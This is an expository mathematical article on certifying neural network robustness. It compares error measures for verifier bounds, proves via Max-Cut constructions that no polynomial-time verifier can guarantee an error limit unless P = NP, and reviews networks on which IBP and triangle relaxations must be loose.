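In the early 1990s Vavasis, in *Approximation algorithms for indefinite quadratic programming*, studied how to minimise a quadratic function under linear constraints. The problem is NP-hard, so Vavasis looked for a nearly optimal point. Combinatorial optimisation already had a definition of "nearly optimal", which compares the error with the optimal value. This suits objectives that count things, such as the vertices in a set, because a count has a natural zero. Vavasis rejected it for continuous problems because adding a constant to the objective changes which points count as nearly optimal, and because the definition is useless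 when the optimum is zero or negative.

Vavasis instead called a point ε-approximate if its value exceeds the minimum by at most ε(b − a), where a and b are the function's minimum and maximum. Rescaling or shifting the objective does not affect whether a point qualifies, and neither does a linear change of the input variables. Vavasis credits an earlier use of this definition to a book by Nemirovsky and Yudin, whose English translation appeared in 1983.

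Bellare and Rogaway (1993), in *The Complexity of Approximating a Nonlinear Program*, adopted the definition and thanked Vavasis for explaining why it was the right one. They argue that measuring a quantity in different units should not affect how good an approximation is.

de Klerk (2006), in *The complexity of optimizing over a simplex, hypercube or sphere*, gives a practical reason. The user usually doesn't know the range in advance. If a function varies by only 0.001 over the region, an additive tolerance of 0.01 accepts every point, including the worst. De Klerk calls the additive version an approximation "in the weak sense". It is weaker only when the range is shorter than 1, though. With a range of 1,000, an additive error of 0.1 is a range-relative error of 0.0001.

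In these optimisation problems, an optimiser returns a point in the region, whose value lies between m and M. Any such point has a range-relative error of at most 1, as both Vavasis and Bellare and Rogaway remark. A verifier's certified bound instead lies outside the range, on the safe side, with no guarantee that it is close to the range. It can therefore have an error of 24.5, which is impossible for an optimiser's point. On this scale, a verifier with an error of 1 does no better than an attack that picks its input blindly, except that the verifier's number is a proven bound.

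Bellare and Rogaway's version of the definition requires only a number close enough to the optimum, which need not be the function's value at any point. A certified bound with a small enough gap qualifies, so a proof that no fast algorithm can find such a number also rules out a fast verifier that guarantees such a gap.

Vavasis's proof also indicates that a range-relative guarantee for a verifier would need an upper bound on the verifier's gap and a lower bound on the range. The algorithm cuts the region into small pieces and replaces the difficult part of the objective with a linear function on each piece, which causes an additive error of at most some θ. The proof then shows that the objective varies by at least θ/ε over the region, so θ is at most ε times the range. For a neural network, evaluating two inputs with different outputs gives a lower bound on the range, but bounding the gap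 is hard.

The terms vary between papers. *On Load Shedding in Complex Event Processing* (2013) takes two definitions from optimisation. It uses "absolute approximation ratio" for error relative to the maximum, which this article would call multiplicative, and "relative approximation ratio" for error relative to the range. Smaller is better in both, so 0.9 is a poor value. *Approximation Algorithms for Optimization of Real-Valued General Conjugate Complex Forms* (2016) also uses "relative approximation ratio", but for the share of the range that the algorithm achieves, so larger is better and 0.9 is a good value.

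That paper also notes that there is no evidence that a limit of either kind implies the other. This is right in general, but one implication holds for an upper bound on an output that is never negative. If U − M ≤ ε(M − m) and m ≥ 0, then U − M ≤ εM, so the ratio U/M is at most 1 + ε. The converse fails for g + 10, where the triangle program gives U = 10.5 against a true maximum of 10.01. The ratio is about 1.05, but the range-relative error is again 24.5.

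### Radii

For a certified radius r, the natural measure is the ratio r₀/r, where r₀ is the minimum adversarial distortion. Weng and colleagues use this ratio to define the quality of a robustness bound. If r₀/r ≤ α, the nearest input with a different decision is between r and αr away. Weng and colleagues also allow α to grow with the number of neurons, so the guarantee may be looser for larger networks.

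A distance is never negative and its zero has a fixed meaning, so nobody can improve the ratio of two distances by shifting the scale. But the unit is arbitrary, so the difference between two distances depends on the unit chosen. On the small digit classifier for which Weng and colleagues had exact results, the average exact distortion exceeds the average certified radius by 0.047 if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and by 11.9 if they run from 0 to 255. The ratio of the averages is 2.5 in either unit. On a classifier with one more layer, the ratio was 3.0.

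Changes to the output that do not change the classifier's decisions do not affect r₀/r either. A constant added to every class score cancels in the margin. Multiplying every score by a positive constant does not change the sign of any margin, or of a bound that scales with it, so both radii stay the same. A range-relative version would make little sense, because each input has a single r₀ rather than a range of values.

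An attack again gives an upper limit when the exact value is too hard to compute. On the small classifier, the attack limits the ratio of the averages to at most 2.6, close to the actual 2.5. For a network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, the averages were 0.0308 for the certified radius and 0.1291 for the attack, so the ratio is at most 4.2. It is unclear from the attack alone how much of that ratio comes from a loose certificate and how much from the attack missing closer inputs.

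### From an output gap to a radius

Most verifiers find a certified radius by bounding the margin at different radii, so a small output gap gives a good radius only if the margin falls steeply enough as the radius grows.

Let m(d) be the smallest margin over the ball of radius d around x₀. It starts at the margin of x₀ itself, never increases as the ball grows, and reaches 0 at r₀. Suppose the verifier's gap is at most η at every radius. Its bound is then positive wherever m(d) > η, so the only radii it can fail to certify are those on the last stretch, where m(d) falls from η to 0. If m(d) falls there by at least s per unit of distance, that stretch is no longer than η/s, and so

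r ≥ r₀ − η/s, and r₀/r ≤ 1/(1 − η/(s·r₀)) when η < s·r₀.

If the margin falls at a constant rate, s·r₀ equals the margin at x₀. An output gap of 1% of that margin then reduces the radius by at most 1%.

Without a lower limit on s, a small gap guarantees very little. Take two margins that both equal 1 at x₀, and a verifier whose bound is 0.01 too low at each radius where it matters:

- m(d) = 1 − d gives r₀ = 1 and r = 0.99, a ratio of about 1.01.
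- m(d) = 1 − 0.99d up to d = 1, and 0.01 − 0.001(d − 1) after that, gives r₀ = 11 and r = 1, a ratio of 11.

If the flat stretch is a hundred times flatter, the ratio becomes 1,001 with the same gap.

This can happen with a real method, CROWN. The network f(x) = 1 − 0.99x + 0.989·ReLU(x − 1), with x₀ = 0, has the second of these margins. (A stable neuron can supply the linear term, for instance by writing x as ReLU(x + 20) − 20.) Over [−d, d] with d > 1, the input of the remaining ReLU runs from −d − 1 to d − 1. This interval extends further below 0 than above it, so CROWN sets the slope of the ReLU's lower line to 0. The lower bound on f is then 1 − 0.99d, which reaches 0 at d ≈ 1.01. CROWN's gap at that radius is about 0.01, but its certified radius is less than a tenth of r₀. With the slope set to 1, the bound is exact for every d between 1 and 11, so optimising the slope recovers the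 full radius.

Certificates based on the Lipschitz constant can fail in the same way. They divide the margin at x₀ by an upper bound K on how fast the margin can change, which gives a safe radius as long as K is valid on a ball at least that large. If K is twice the true constant, the radius is half what the true constant would give, and the same holds for any other factor. But even the exact constant can give a poor radius, because that radius is the distance at which the margin would reach zero if it kept falling at its steepest rate. In the last example the steepest slope is 0.99, so the certified radius is only 1/0.99 ≈ 1.01, although r₀ is 11.

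The output gap can also be large when the radius ratio is close to 1. If the margin is 1000 − 1000d and the bound is 900 − 1000d, the gap is 100, but r₀ = 1 and r = 0.9, so the ratio is about 1.11.

### Choosing a measure

A user with a fixed safety threshold needs the additive gap. The threshold is in the output's own units, so it doesn't matter that rescaling the output would change the gap. A verifier with a gap of at most η proves every property that holds with more than η to spare. In the aircraft example, a gap of five points is harmless if the highest score in the region is 1400, but it can prevent a proof if the highest score is 1498. A range-relative error of only 1% still allows a gap of 10 points if scores vary by 1,000 points over the region.

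Range-relative error is better for comparing how tightly a method bounds different networks, because their outputs may be on different scales. However, it can make a useful bound look poor when a network's output hardly varies. If g + 5 were a classification margin, it would lie between 4.99 and 5.01. The certified bound of 4.5 would be well above zero and so would prove robustness, but the range-relative error would be 24.5. When two verifiers are compared on the same network and region, the higher valid lower bound is tighter, and the difference between the two bounds equals the difference between their gaps, even if m is unknown.

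To find how far an input can move before the decision changes, a user needs the ratio r₀/r. If the ratio is 2 and the certified radius r is 0.03, the nearest change of decision is at r₀ = 0.06. An output gap of 0.01 at the same certified radius does not give that distance unless the user also knows how fast the margin falls beyond that radius.

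## Why no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee an error limit

Computing a ReLU network's true minimum exactly is NP-hard, but this alone does not rule out a fast verifier whose bound is always close. Some NP-hard problems have fast algorithms with guaranteed accuracy. One is Max-Cut, where the task is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that the edges between the groups have the largest possible total weight. No polynomial-time algorithm solves it exactly unless P = NP, but Weng and colleagues point out that a simple one always achieves at least half the optimum. (This holds when no edge has a negative weight.)

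No polynomial-time verifier can guarantee such an error limit for all ReLU networks unless P = NP. The proof uses a version of Max-Cut that allows negative weights. Max-Cut is a maximisation problem, so it is easier to work with the true maximum M and a certified upper bound U. Negating the last layer's weights and bias turns a maximum into a minimum, so limits on the additive and range-relative errors of upper bounds also apply to lower bounds.

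### A network whose maximum is a cut

Take a graph with vertices 1 to n and give each edge between vertices i and j a whole-number weight w_ij, which may be negative. A cut divides the vertices into a group S and the rest. Its weight is the sum of the weights of all edges that have one end in each group. The cut network is

φ(x) = Σ w_ij (ReLU(x_i − x_j) + ReLU(x_j − x_i)), for x in the unit cube,

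where the sum runs over the edges and every input x_i lies between 0 and 1. The network has one input per vertex and a single hidden layer with two neurons per edge. One of an edge's two ReLUs outputs the size of the difference and the other outputs 0, so together they give |x_i − x_j|.

If every input is 0 or 1, the inputs equal to 1 form a group S. Each edge between S and the other inputs contributes its full weight to φ(x), and every other edge contributes 0, so φ(x) is the weight of the cut.

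Inputs with entries strictly between 0 and 1 cannot give a larger output than inputs of only 0s and 1s. Suppose t is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and S is the set of vertices with x_i > t. The edge between i and j crosses this cut when t falls between x_i and x_j, which happens with probability |x_i − x_j|. The output φ(x) is therefore the average weight of these random cuts, which cannot exceed the largest cut weight. So M is the largest cut weight. An empty S gives a cut of weight 0, so M is never negative, and M = 0 exactly when no cut has positive weight.

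Froese and colleagues introduced this network in their work on injectivity, where its inputs range over all real numbers. They also proved that deciding whether a graph has a cut of positive weight is NP-complete, by a reduction from Densest Cut, which was already known to be NP-hard. Densest Cut is the problem of deciding, given a graph and a fraction a/b, whether some cut has edges between more than a/b of the vertex pairs it separates.

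To translate this into a question about positive cuts, give weight b − a to every pair of vertices with an edge between them and weight −a to every other pair. (Froese and colleagues multiply both weights by b, which changes nothing.) If a cut separates p pairs and e of them have an edge, its weight is

(b − a)e − a(p − e) = be − ap,

which is positive exactly when e/p > a/b. For the fraction ½, the weights are 1 and −1, and a cut is positive if more than half of the separated pairs have an edge.

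Deciding whether M > 0 is therefore NP-complete, even for networks with one hidden layer.

### No ratio is possible

Suppose a polynomial-time verifier guaranteed M ≤ U ≤ αM for some finite α. It would return U = 0 on a cut network with M = 0 and a positive U on one with M > 0. Checking whether U is 0 would then decide whether the graph has a positive cut, so such a verifier can exist only if P = NP.

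This argument rules out a guarantee for any α, whether it is 1.01, 1,000,000 or a value that grows with the network. In their later work on zonotope containment, Froese and colleagues state the general result that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

A graph with three vertices shows what goes wrong for the methods described earlier. Let the edge between vertices 1 and 2 have weight 1, and let the other two edges have weight −2. Separating either vertex 1 or vertex 2 from the others gives 1 − 2 = −1, and separating vertex 3 gives −4. The best cut is the empty one, so M = 0.

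Interval bound propagation (IBP) puts every ReLU output between 0 and 1. It allows the two ReLUs on the positive edge to be 1 at the same time and the negative edges to contribute 0, which gives U = 2.

The triangle program does somewhat better. For an edge with difference d = x_i − x_j, its two upper constraints are (1 + d)/2 and (1 − d)/2, which add up to 1, so the program can count the positive edge as fully cut even when d = 0. It sets all three inputs equal, which makes the negative edges contribute nothing, and returns U = 1. By the same reasoning, the triangle program returns the sum of the positive weights on any cut network. If the positive edge had weight 3 instead of 1, separating vertex 1 would give a cut of weight 1, and the program would return 3. Its answer is positive in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell whether a positive cut exists.

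The result does not depend on the case M = 0, where a ratio guarantee requires an exact answer. We can multiply all the weights by a whole number c and add a bias of 1 to the output. The new network, 1 + cφ, has a maximum of 1 if no cut is positive and at least 1 + c otherwise. A verifier with ratio α returns at most α in the first case and at least 1 + c in the second. If c is at least α, these answers cannot overlap, so the verifier again decides an NP-complete question.

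The same limit applies to attacks. If a polynomial-time attack always found an input with φ(x) ≥ M/α, it would find a positive output whenever one existed.

### No additive error is possible

The weights are whole numbers, so every cut has a whole-number weight and M is either 0 or at least 1. A polynomial-time verifier that guaranteed U ≤ M + η with η below 1 would return less than 1 when M = 0 and at least 1 otherwise, and so would again determine whether a positive cut exists.

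For larger η, multiplying the last layer by a whole number c greater than η makes the maximum either 0 or at least c. The verifier then returns at most η in the first case and at least c in the second, so its answer still separates the two. Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee a fixed additive error, however large. Because the number of digits in c grows only logarithmically with c, the same argument rules out even an η that grows exponentially with the length of the network's description.

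A polynomial-time verifier can guarantee an additive error limit that depends on the weights, and the earlier formula for the width of IBP's output interval provides one. For the three-vertex graph with weights 1, −2 and −2, the formula gives 20, while the actual interval, [−8, 2], has a width of 10. Multiplying the last layer by c also multiplies this limit by c, so it never becomes small enough to separate the two cases.

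### Fixing the scale of the output

Multiplying the last layer by a constant helps only because the output has no fixed scale. A fairer question is what a verifier can guarantee when every output lies between 0 and 1.

Dividing φ by the sum of its absolute weights puts the output between −1 and 1, but it also shrinks the difference between the two cases. For a graph whose absolute weights add up to 1,000, that difference could be as small as 0.001. The argument therefore doesn't settle whether a fast verifier could guarantee an error of, for example, 0.01.

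The second work by Froese and colleagues contains a network with a better-controlled scale. They start from a graph whose vertices have k colours and ask whether it contains a multicoloured clique, meaning k vertices, one of each colour, with an edge between every two. Deciding this is NP-hard. Their network has one hidden layer and one input per colour:

- Each vertex has a whole number as its code. For each colour, three ReLUs per vertex form a narrow spike that reaches 1 when the input equals the vertex's code and is 0 if the input is more than ⅛ away.
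- For each pair of colours, further spikes depend on the sum of the two inputs. They reach 1 when the sum matches the codes of two vertices with an edge between them. Froese and colleagues choose the codes so that no two pairs of vertices have the same sum, which means the sum identifies the edge.

The output is the sum of all the spikes and lies between 0 and K = k + k(k − 1)/2, the number of colours plus the number of colour pairs. Its maximum is K if the clique exists and at most K − 1 if it does not. Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee an error below 1 on these networks, and this holds without rescaling the output. But with ten colours K is 55, so an error of 1 is less than 2% of K, and the percentage falls as k grows.

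A second hidden layer removes the problem. Froese and colleagues use a pair of neurons elsewhere to keep a sum S between 0 and 1, by computing ReLU(S) − ReLU(S − 1). This expression is 0 for negative S, equals S between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 from there on. Applied to the cut network, it gives

g(x) = ReLU(φ(x)) − ReLU(φ(x) − 1).

Every output of g lies between 0 and 1. If no cut has positive weight, then φ is never above 0 and g is 0 everywhere. If some cut has positive weight, that weight is at least 1, so g reaches 1. The maximum of g is therefore either 0 or 1.

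A verifier with a guaranteed error η below 1 would return less than 1 in the first case and at least 1 in the second. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee an error below 1 for all networks with two hidden layers and outputs between 0 and 1. A verifier can already guarantee an error of at most 1 for these networks by always returning U = 1, without examining the network.

### Narrow networks and other activations

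The hidden layers in these constructions grow with the graph, but Bournez and colleagues show that verification is NP-complete even with four neurons per layer.

The construction uses a network that maps four numbers between 0 and 1 to four numbers between 0 and 1, and applies it repeatedly to its own output. Applying it T times is equivalent to running an ordinary deep network with four neurons per layer. The repeated network simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It stores the machine's memory as numbers whose base-4 digits are all 1 or 3. A gap separates the numbers that begin with 1 from those that begin with 3, so a continuous function can read the first digit.

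Almost no point in an input region is a valid encoding of this kind, and an invalid one could put the network in an accepting state by accident. Bournez and colleagues therefore reserve the fourth number as a warning flag. It starts at 0, rises if the simulation reads a digit other than 1 or 3, and never falls. For example, ⅛ is 0.02 in base 4, and because its first digit is 0, the flag rises to ½ in the first step. The simulation counts as accepting only if the flag is still 0.

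From this construction they conclude that approximating the lowest output over all starting points and up to T steps is NP-hard for every additive error below ¼. If T has no limit, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve it. They support the ¼ with only a one-sentence argument about the flag. The flag is continuous, so it can be very close to 0 for an input that barely fails the digit test, and the argument does not explain why the gap still holds for such inputs. The clipped cut network g is therefore a firmer basis for the general claim about outputs between 0 and 1, while their work extends the claim to very narrow networks.

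The result also holds for networks that use smooth functions such as tanh, the sigmoid or GELU in place of ReLU. With six neurons per layer, guaranteeing some fixed additive error is still NP-hard.

### Range-relative error

The clipped network g needs one change before it can be used to test range-relative error, because g is constant when no cut is positive, which leaves the error undefined.

A slight tilt fixes this, as it did for the running example. Add another input z between 0 and 1, and let

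h(x, z) = g(x) + κz, for some κ > 0.

The minimum of h is 0. Its maximum is κ if no cut is positive and 1 + κ if one is, so its range is never shorter than κ. A verifier with a guaranteed range-relative error of ε returns at most (1 + ε)κ in the first case and at least 1 + κ in the second. If εκ < 1, these answers cannot overlap, so the verifier's answer shows whether a cut is positive. We can choose a small enough κ for any ε, such as κ = 0.04 for the error of 24.5 in the earlier example. So no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee a range-relative error for networks with two hidden layers unless P = NP, even if the network's output always varies.

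For one hidden layer, ordinary Max-Cut gives a weaker limit. If all weights in the cut network are positive or zero, φ is never negative and equals 0 when all inputs are equal, so its minimum is 0 and its range has length M, the largest cut weight. Johan Håstad proved in a 2001 paper that it is NP-hard to approximate this weight within any ratio below 17/16. A range-relative error of ε would give U ≤ (1 + ε)M, so no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee an error below 1/16, or 6.25%, unless P = NP.

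Håstad's theorem also shows that the difficulty remains at a fixed output scale without the second hidden layer. Dividing φ by W, the sum of all the weights, puts the outputs between 0 and 1. If we assign each vertex to a group by tossing a coin, each edge has an even chance of crossing the cut, so the average cut weight is W/2 and the rescaled maximum is at least ½. An additive error below 1/32 would then keep the ratio U/M below 17/16, which Håstad's theorem rules out.

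The coin-tossing argument also limits the triangle program's error on these particular networks. It shows that M is at least W/2, where W is the sum of the positive weights. The program returns W, so its range-relative error is at most 1. For three vertices with all three edges of weight 1, the largest cut has weight 2 and the program returns 3, so the error is ½. The argument fails if negative weights are allowed, because the average cut may then have negative weight.

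### Certified radii

For certified radii in the ℓ₁ norm, Weng and colleagues proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio r₀/r of (1 − o(1)) ln n for every ReLU network with n neurons. Here ln is the natural logarithm and o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to 0 as n grows. They write the limit as 0.99 ln n in their summary.

The logarithm ln n grows slowly, from about 6.9 for 1,000 neurons to 9.2 for 10,000 and 13.8 for a million. But it eventually exceeds any constant, so the theorem rules out every constant ratio. Because the theorem describes how the ratio grows with n, it does not set a limit for a particular size such as 10,000 neurons. It also does not imply that any fast algorithm achieves a ratio of ln n.

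The constant 0.99 depends on what n measures. Weng and colleagues derive their theorem from Set Cover, which asks for the fewest given sets that together cover all the elements. In the proof, n is the number of elements, but the network also needs neurons for the sets and for computing maxima and minima. If the network has N neurons and N is at most n^k for some constant k, the limit in terms of N is roughly (ln N)/k, which still grows without bound but has a smaller constant.

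They also prove a version under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. Under this stronger assumption, even an algorithm that takes 2^(o(n^c)) steps, for some fixed c between 0 and 1, cannot guarantee the ratio. Giving a verifier somewhat more than polynomial time would therefore not be enough.

The cut network gives a stronger limit. Let the classification margin be

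f(x) = ½ − φ(x), with x₀ = 0,

and let the inputs take any real values. The output φ depends only on differences between inputs and grows in proportion to them, so if φ is never positive on the unit cube, it is never positive anywhere. When no cut is positive, the margin therefore stays at or above ½, no input changes the decision, and r₀ is infinite. When some cut S is positive, setting the inputs in S to ½ and the others to 0 gives φ ≥ ½, so r₀ is finite.

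A verifier with any finite ratio would have to report an infinite radius in the first case and a finite one in the second, which would decide whether a positive cut exists. So no finite ratio is possible for networks that may have no adversarial input.

As with M = 0, the infinite value is convenient but unnecessary. Add an input z and a large whole number D:

f(x, z) = ½ − Dφ(x) − z/2, with x₀ and z starting at 0.

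If no cut is positive, the margin reaches 0 only when z is at least 1, and it does so at x = 0, z = 1, so r₀ = 1. If a cut S is positive, setting the inputs in S to 1/(2D) makes Dφ at least ½, so the margin is at or below 0 with z unchanged. The ℓ₁ distance to this point is at most n/(2D), where n is now the number of vertices, and the ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ distances are no larger.

A verifier with ratio α must certify at least 1/α in the first case and at most n/(2D) in the second. If D is greater than αn/2, its answer distinguishes the two cases. Therefore, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee any ratio in any of the three norms, even for networks with one hidden layer and an adversarial input at a distance of at most 1.

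The ln n theorem still matters because it applies even when large weights are excluded. The cut network needs weights that grow with α, so its margin falls very steeply near the starting point, but the networks in Weng and colleagues' proof need no weights larger than 1.

### From hardness to loose instances

The table lists the error limits that no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee for all ReLU networks if P ≠ NP. For example, "below 1/16" means that the arguments above rule out guaranteeing any limit smaller than 1/16, but a polynomial-time verifier may or may not be able to guarantee a larger one.

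| Guarantee | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio U/M | any α | any α |
| Additive error, any output scale | any η | any η |
| Additive error, outputs from 0 to 1 | η below 1/32 | η below 1 |
| Range-relative error | ε below 1/16 | any ε |
| Radius ratio r₀/r | any α | any α |

Each entry implies that loose bounds exist. For ratios, if P ≠ NP, then for every sound polynomial-time verifier and every α, there is a network and a region on which U > αM. Otherwise, the verifier would satisfy U ≤ αM on every instance and would decide an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

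Let g be the clipped network and f(x) = 1 − g(x), and consider the safety property that f is above 0 on the unit cube. If the graph has no positive cut, f is 1 everywhere, so the property holds by the widest margin possible for outputs between 0 and 1. If the graph has a positive cut, the minimum of f is 0, so the property is false and a sound verifier's lower bound L is at most 0. If a polynomial-time verifier returned L > 0 whenever f is 1 everywhere, we could therefore tell from the sign of L whether the graph has a positive cut.

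So if P ≠ NP, every sound polynomial-time verifier fails to prove that the output is above 0 for some network whose output is exactly 1 everywhere in the region. This also rules out any ratio guarantee of the form m ≤ αL, since such a guarantee would force L to be positive whenever m = 1.

Every such verifier must fail in this way on infinitely many inputs. If there were only finitely many failures, a programmer could store the correct answers in a list and add a step that checks the list first. The improved verifier would still run in polynomial time and would never fail, which contradicts P ≠ NP.

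Which instances are loose depends on the verifier. No single network makes every fast verifier fail, because for any given network, some fast verifier has the right answer stored in its list. For example, on the graph with weights 1, −2 and −2, the triangle program with its own intervals for the hidden neurons gives L = 0 for f = 1 − g, which is just too low to prove f > 0. Checking all four of the graph's cuts, including the empty one, settles the question. A graph with 50 vertices has about 560 trillion cuts, so checking them all is no longer practical.

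The result also applies to combinations of methods. A procedure that runs ten polynomial-time verifiers and keeps the best bound is itself a polynomial-time verifier, so its bounds are also loose on some instances. The same is true of a complete verifier that stops after a polynomial number of steps.

The argument shows that if P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time verifier has loose instances, but it does not identify them or indicate how large they are. A verifier could in principle be tight on every network small enough to fit in a computer and still be loose on infinitely many larger ones. Showing that a particular method is loose on a particular network requires computing both the bound and the true value.

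The argument also does not show how common loose instances are. It covers the worst case over all possible networks, including those built from graphs with carefully chosen weights. Training is not designed to produce such networks, and nothing in the proofs implies that it does so by accident. Bournez and colleagues note of their own results that a worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how verifiers behave on trained networks.

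For the same reason, a loose bound on a trained network is not evidence that the network is a hard instance. The triangle program's bound is loose on the running example because of the relaxation, yet that network has only two linear pieces on the interval, and checking each of them gives the exact answer.

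## Networks on which particular relaxations must be loose

If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time verifier has loose instances, but the hardness proofs do not identify them. Researchers have found specific loose instances for the relaxations that verifiers commonly use. Their proofs compare a method's bound directly with the true value, so they do not assume P ≠ NP and hold even for methods with unlimited computing time. But each proof covers only one family of relaxations, and a method outside that family may be exact on the same network.

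Some of these results give a single network that a family of methods cannot bound exactly. Others show that every ReLU network for a particular task, such as finding the larger of two numbers, has a region on which the method is loose.

### Interval bound propagation

Take three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, and a classifier that should give a negative output at the outer two and a positive output at 0. The network

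f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

does this. It equals 1 − |x|, so each point can move by any distance below 1 without changing the sign of the output. For inputs in [−c, c], interval bound propagation (IBP) puts both ReLU outputs in [0, c] and returns the lower bound 1 − 2c. It therefore proves that the output stays positive around 0 only for c < ½, half the true radius.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for any ReLU network that gives the right sign at every input closer than 1 to one of the three points, IBP fails to prove this at some radius below 1.

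Their proof starts from the points −1 and 1, where the output changes sign and so, by continuity, equals 0. The output is positive between them, so it rises and then falls. ReLU and multiplication by a constant cannot produce this from a quantity that only rises or only falls, so somewhere the network must add a rising term to a falling one. For example, if one term rises from 0 at x = −1 to 2 at x = 1 while the other falls from 3 to 1, they add up to 3 at both inputs. IBP keeps only their ranges, [0, 2] and [1, 3]. The midpoints of these ranges, 1 and 2, also add up to 3, and they stay inside the ranges if both ranges shrink slightly. IBP's range for the sum therefore still contains 3 on an input interval slightly smaller than [−1, 1]. Mirman and colleagues extend this argument to the whole network to find an interval strictly between −1 and 1 on which IBP's output range contains 0.

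The theorem rules out perfect IBP bounds but not nearly perfect ones. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) had already shown that, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any ε > 0, some ReLU network approximates the function and has IBP bounds within ε of the function's true range on every box in the region. For 1 − |x|, this gives a network for which IBP proves all three signs at radius 0.99, or any radius below 1 chosen in advance. Mirman and colleagues offer their theorem as an explanation for the low accuracy of provably robust classifiers. It seems too weak to explain this alone, since users rarely need certificates that reach the decision boundary.

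Mirman and colleagues also proved a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. The points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on, and their required outputs are −1 and 1 in turn. For any radius α up to 1, once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, IBP cannot prove all the signs at radius α for any such network, however wide. That is 9 points for α = ½ and 25 for α = 0.1.

This happens because the output has to turn around near each point, and each turn needs neurons that switch on there. A neuron that switches on stays on for all inputs further in the same direction, so active neurons accumulate towards the two ends of the row. Their slopes largely cancel in the actual output, but IBP adds their absolute values. At one of the ends this sum exceeds 2/α, which makes the output interval wide enough to contain 0. A network with one hidden layer can still classify any such row of points robustly, and deeper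 networks can also avoid the problem with IBP, as the approximation theorem shows.

### Relaxing one ReLU at a time

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes linear bound propagation and the triangle program in a common framework. The verifier keeps the weighted sums as exact equations and replaces each ReLU separately with two inequalities, which bound the neuron's output below by a convex function of its input and above by a concave one. Fast-Lin, CROWN and the triangle program differ in the functions they use.

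For any given intervals on the hidden neurons, the triangle program is the best method in this framework, because the triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph. Every solution feasible for the triangle program is also feasible for the other methods, so their minimum cannot be higher. Computing the hidden intervals with triangle programs too gives the tightest bound the framework allows, a limit that Salman and colleagues call the convex relaxation barrier. They proved that this limit also applies to methods based on Lagrangian duality, which penalize violations of the network's equations instead of enforcing them.

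To find out how much the barrier matters, they solved this best version exactly. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They compared the results with those from an attack, an exact solver with a one-hour time limit, and a fast method by Wong and Kolter that amounts to linear bound propagation with fixed slopes.

One measure was the robust error, the share of test images for which the network misclassifies the image or some input within ε of it. An attack gives a lower bound on this error, and a verifier gives an upper bound. The table shows results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

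| Training | ε | Attack: at least | Exact solver | Best triangle program: at most | Fixed slopes: at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For verifiability | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The exact solver ran out of time on some images for the first two networks, so it gives only a range for their robust error. For the ordinary network, it proved that the robust error is at most 13.48%, while the triangle program could only prove a bound of 26.41%. Therefore, at least 12.9% of the test images are safe, but no method in the framework can verify them. For the network trained on adversarial examples, this share is at least 27.2%.

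Salman and colleagues also measured certified radii on ten images from each of two data sets. The attack's distance was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for digit classifiers with ordinary or adversarial training, and 1.5 to 2 times for classifiers of small colour photographs. These figures are upper limits on the ratio r₀/r.

These measurements leave open whether a better-chosen network for the same task would have exact bounds. But Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that no finite ReLU network that computes the very simple function max(x, y) has exact triangle bounds on every box.

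The obvious network for this function is y + ReLU(x − y). On the unit square, x − y lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle's upper line gives

y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2,

which reaches 3/2 at x = y = 1. The true maximum is 1.

The proof for all other networks uses a small square on the diagonal x = y. A finite network has finitely many linear pieces, so there is such a square in which every ReLU either stays on one side of 0 or switches exactly at x = y. Baader and colleagues show that, on this square, the triangle relaxation of the whole network is at least as loose as that of a network of the form b + px + qy + αReLU(x − y). The only network of this form that computes the maximum is y + ReLU(x − y), so the earlier loose bound also applies here. If the square has side s, the certified maximum is too high by at least s/2. The output's range on the square is s, so the range-relative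 error is at least ½.

This failure is surprising because the exact bounds are easy to find. The function never decreases in either input, so its minimum and maximum on a box are at two corners. The failure also requires two inputs. Baader and colleagues show that every convex piecewise linear function of one input has a network that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly on every interval, while no network for |x| has this property under IBP.

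The barrier also depends on what counts as relaxing one neuron. The triangle relaxation treats a ReLU as a function of one number, the weighted sum that enters it. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) treat it as a function of all the inputs to that sum and take the smallest convex set containing the graph of this function. For ReLU(x − y) on the unit square, this adds the constraints ReLU(x − y) ≤ x and ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y. The second constraint implies that y + ReLU(x − y) is at most 1, which is its exact maximum.

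For a neuron with n inputs, the triangle relaxation can allow an output that is higher than the tighter set allows by an amount proportional to n. The tighter set may need exponentially many inequalities, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues showed how to find a violated one in linear time, so a verifier can add them to a linear program as needed and still finish in polynomial time. They also used the same idea to build a fast propagation method, which verified more instances in their experiments than the linear program with the triangle relaxation.

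### Relaxing several ReLUs together

A multi-neuron relaxation adds constraints that link several ReLUs in the same layer. The equation ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, which made the triangle program exact on the running example, is one such constraint.

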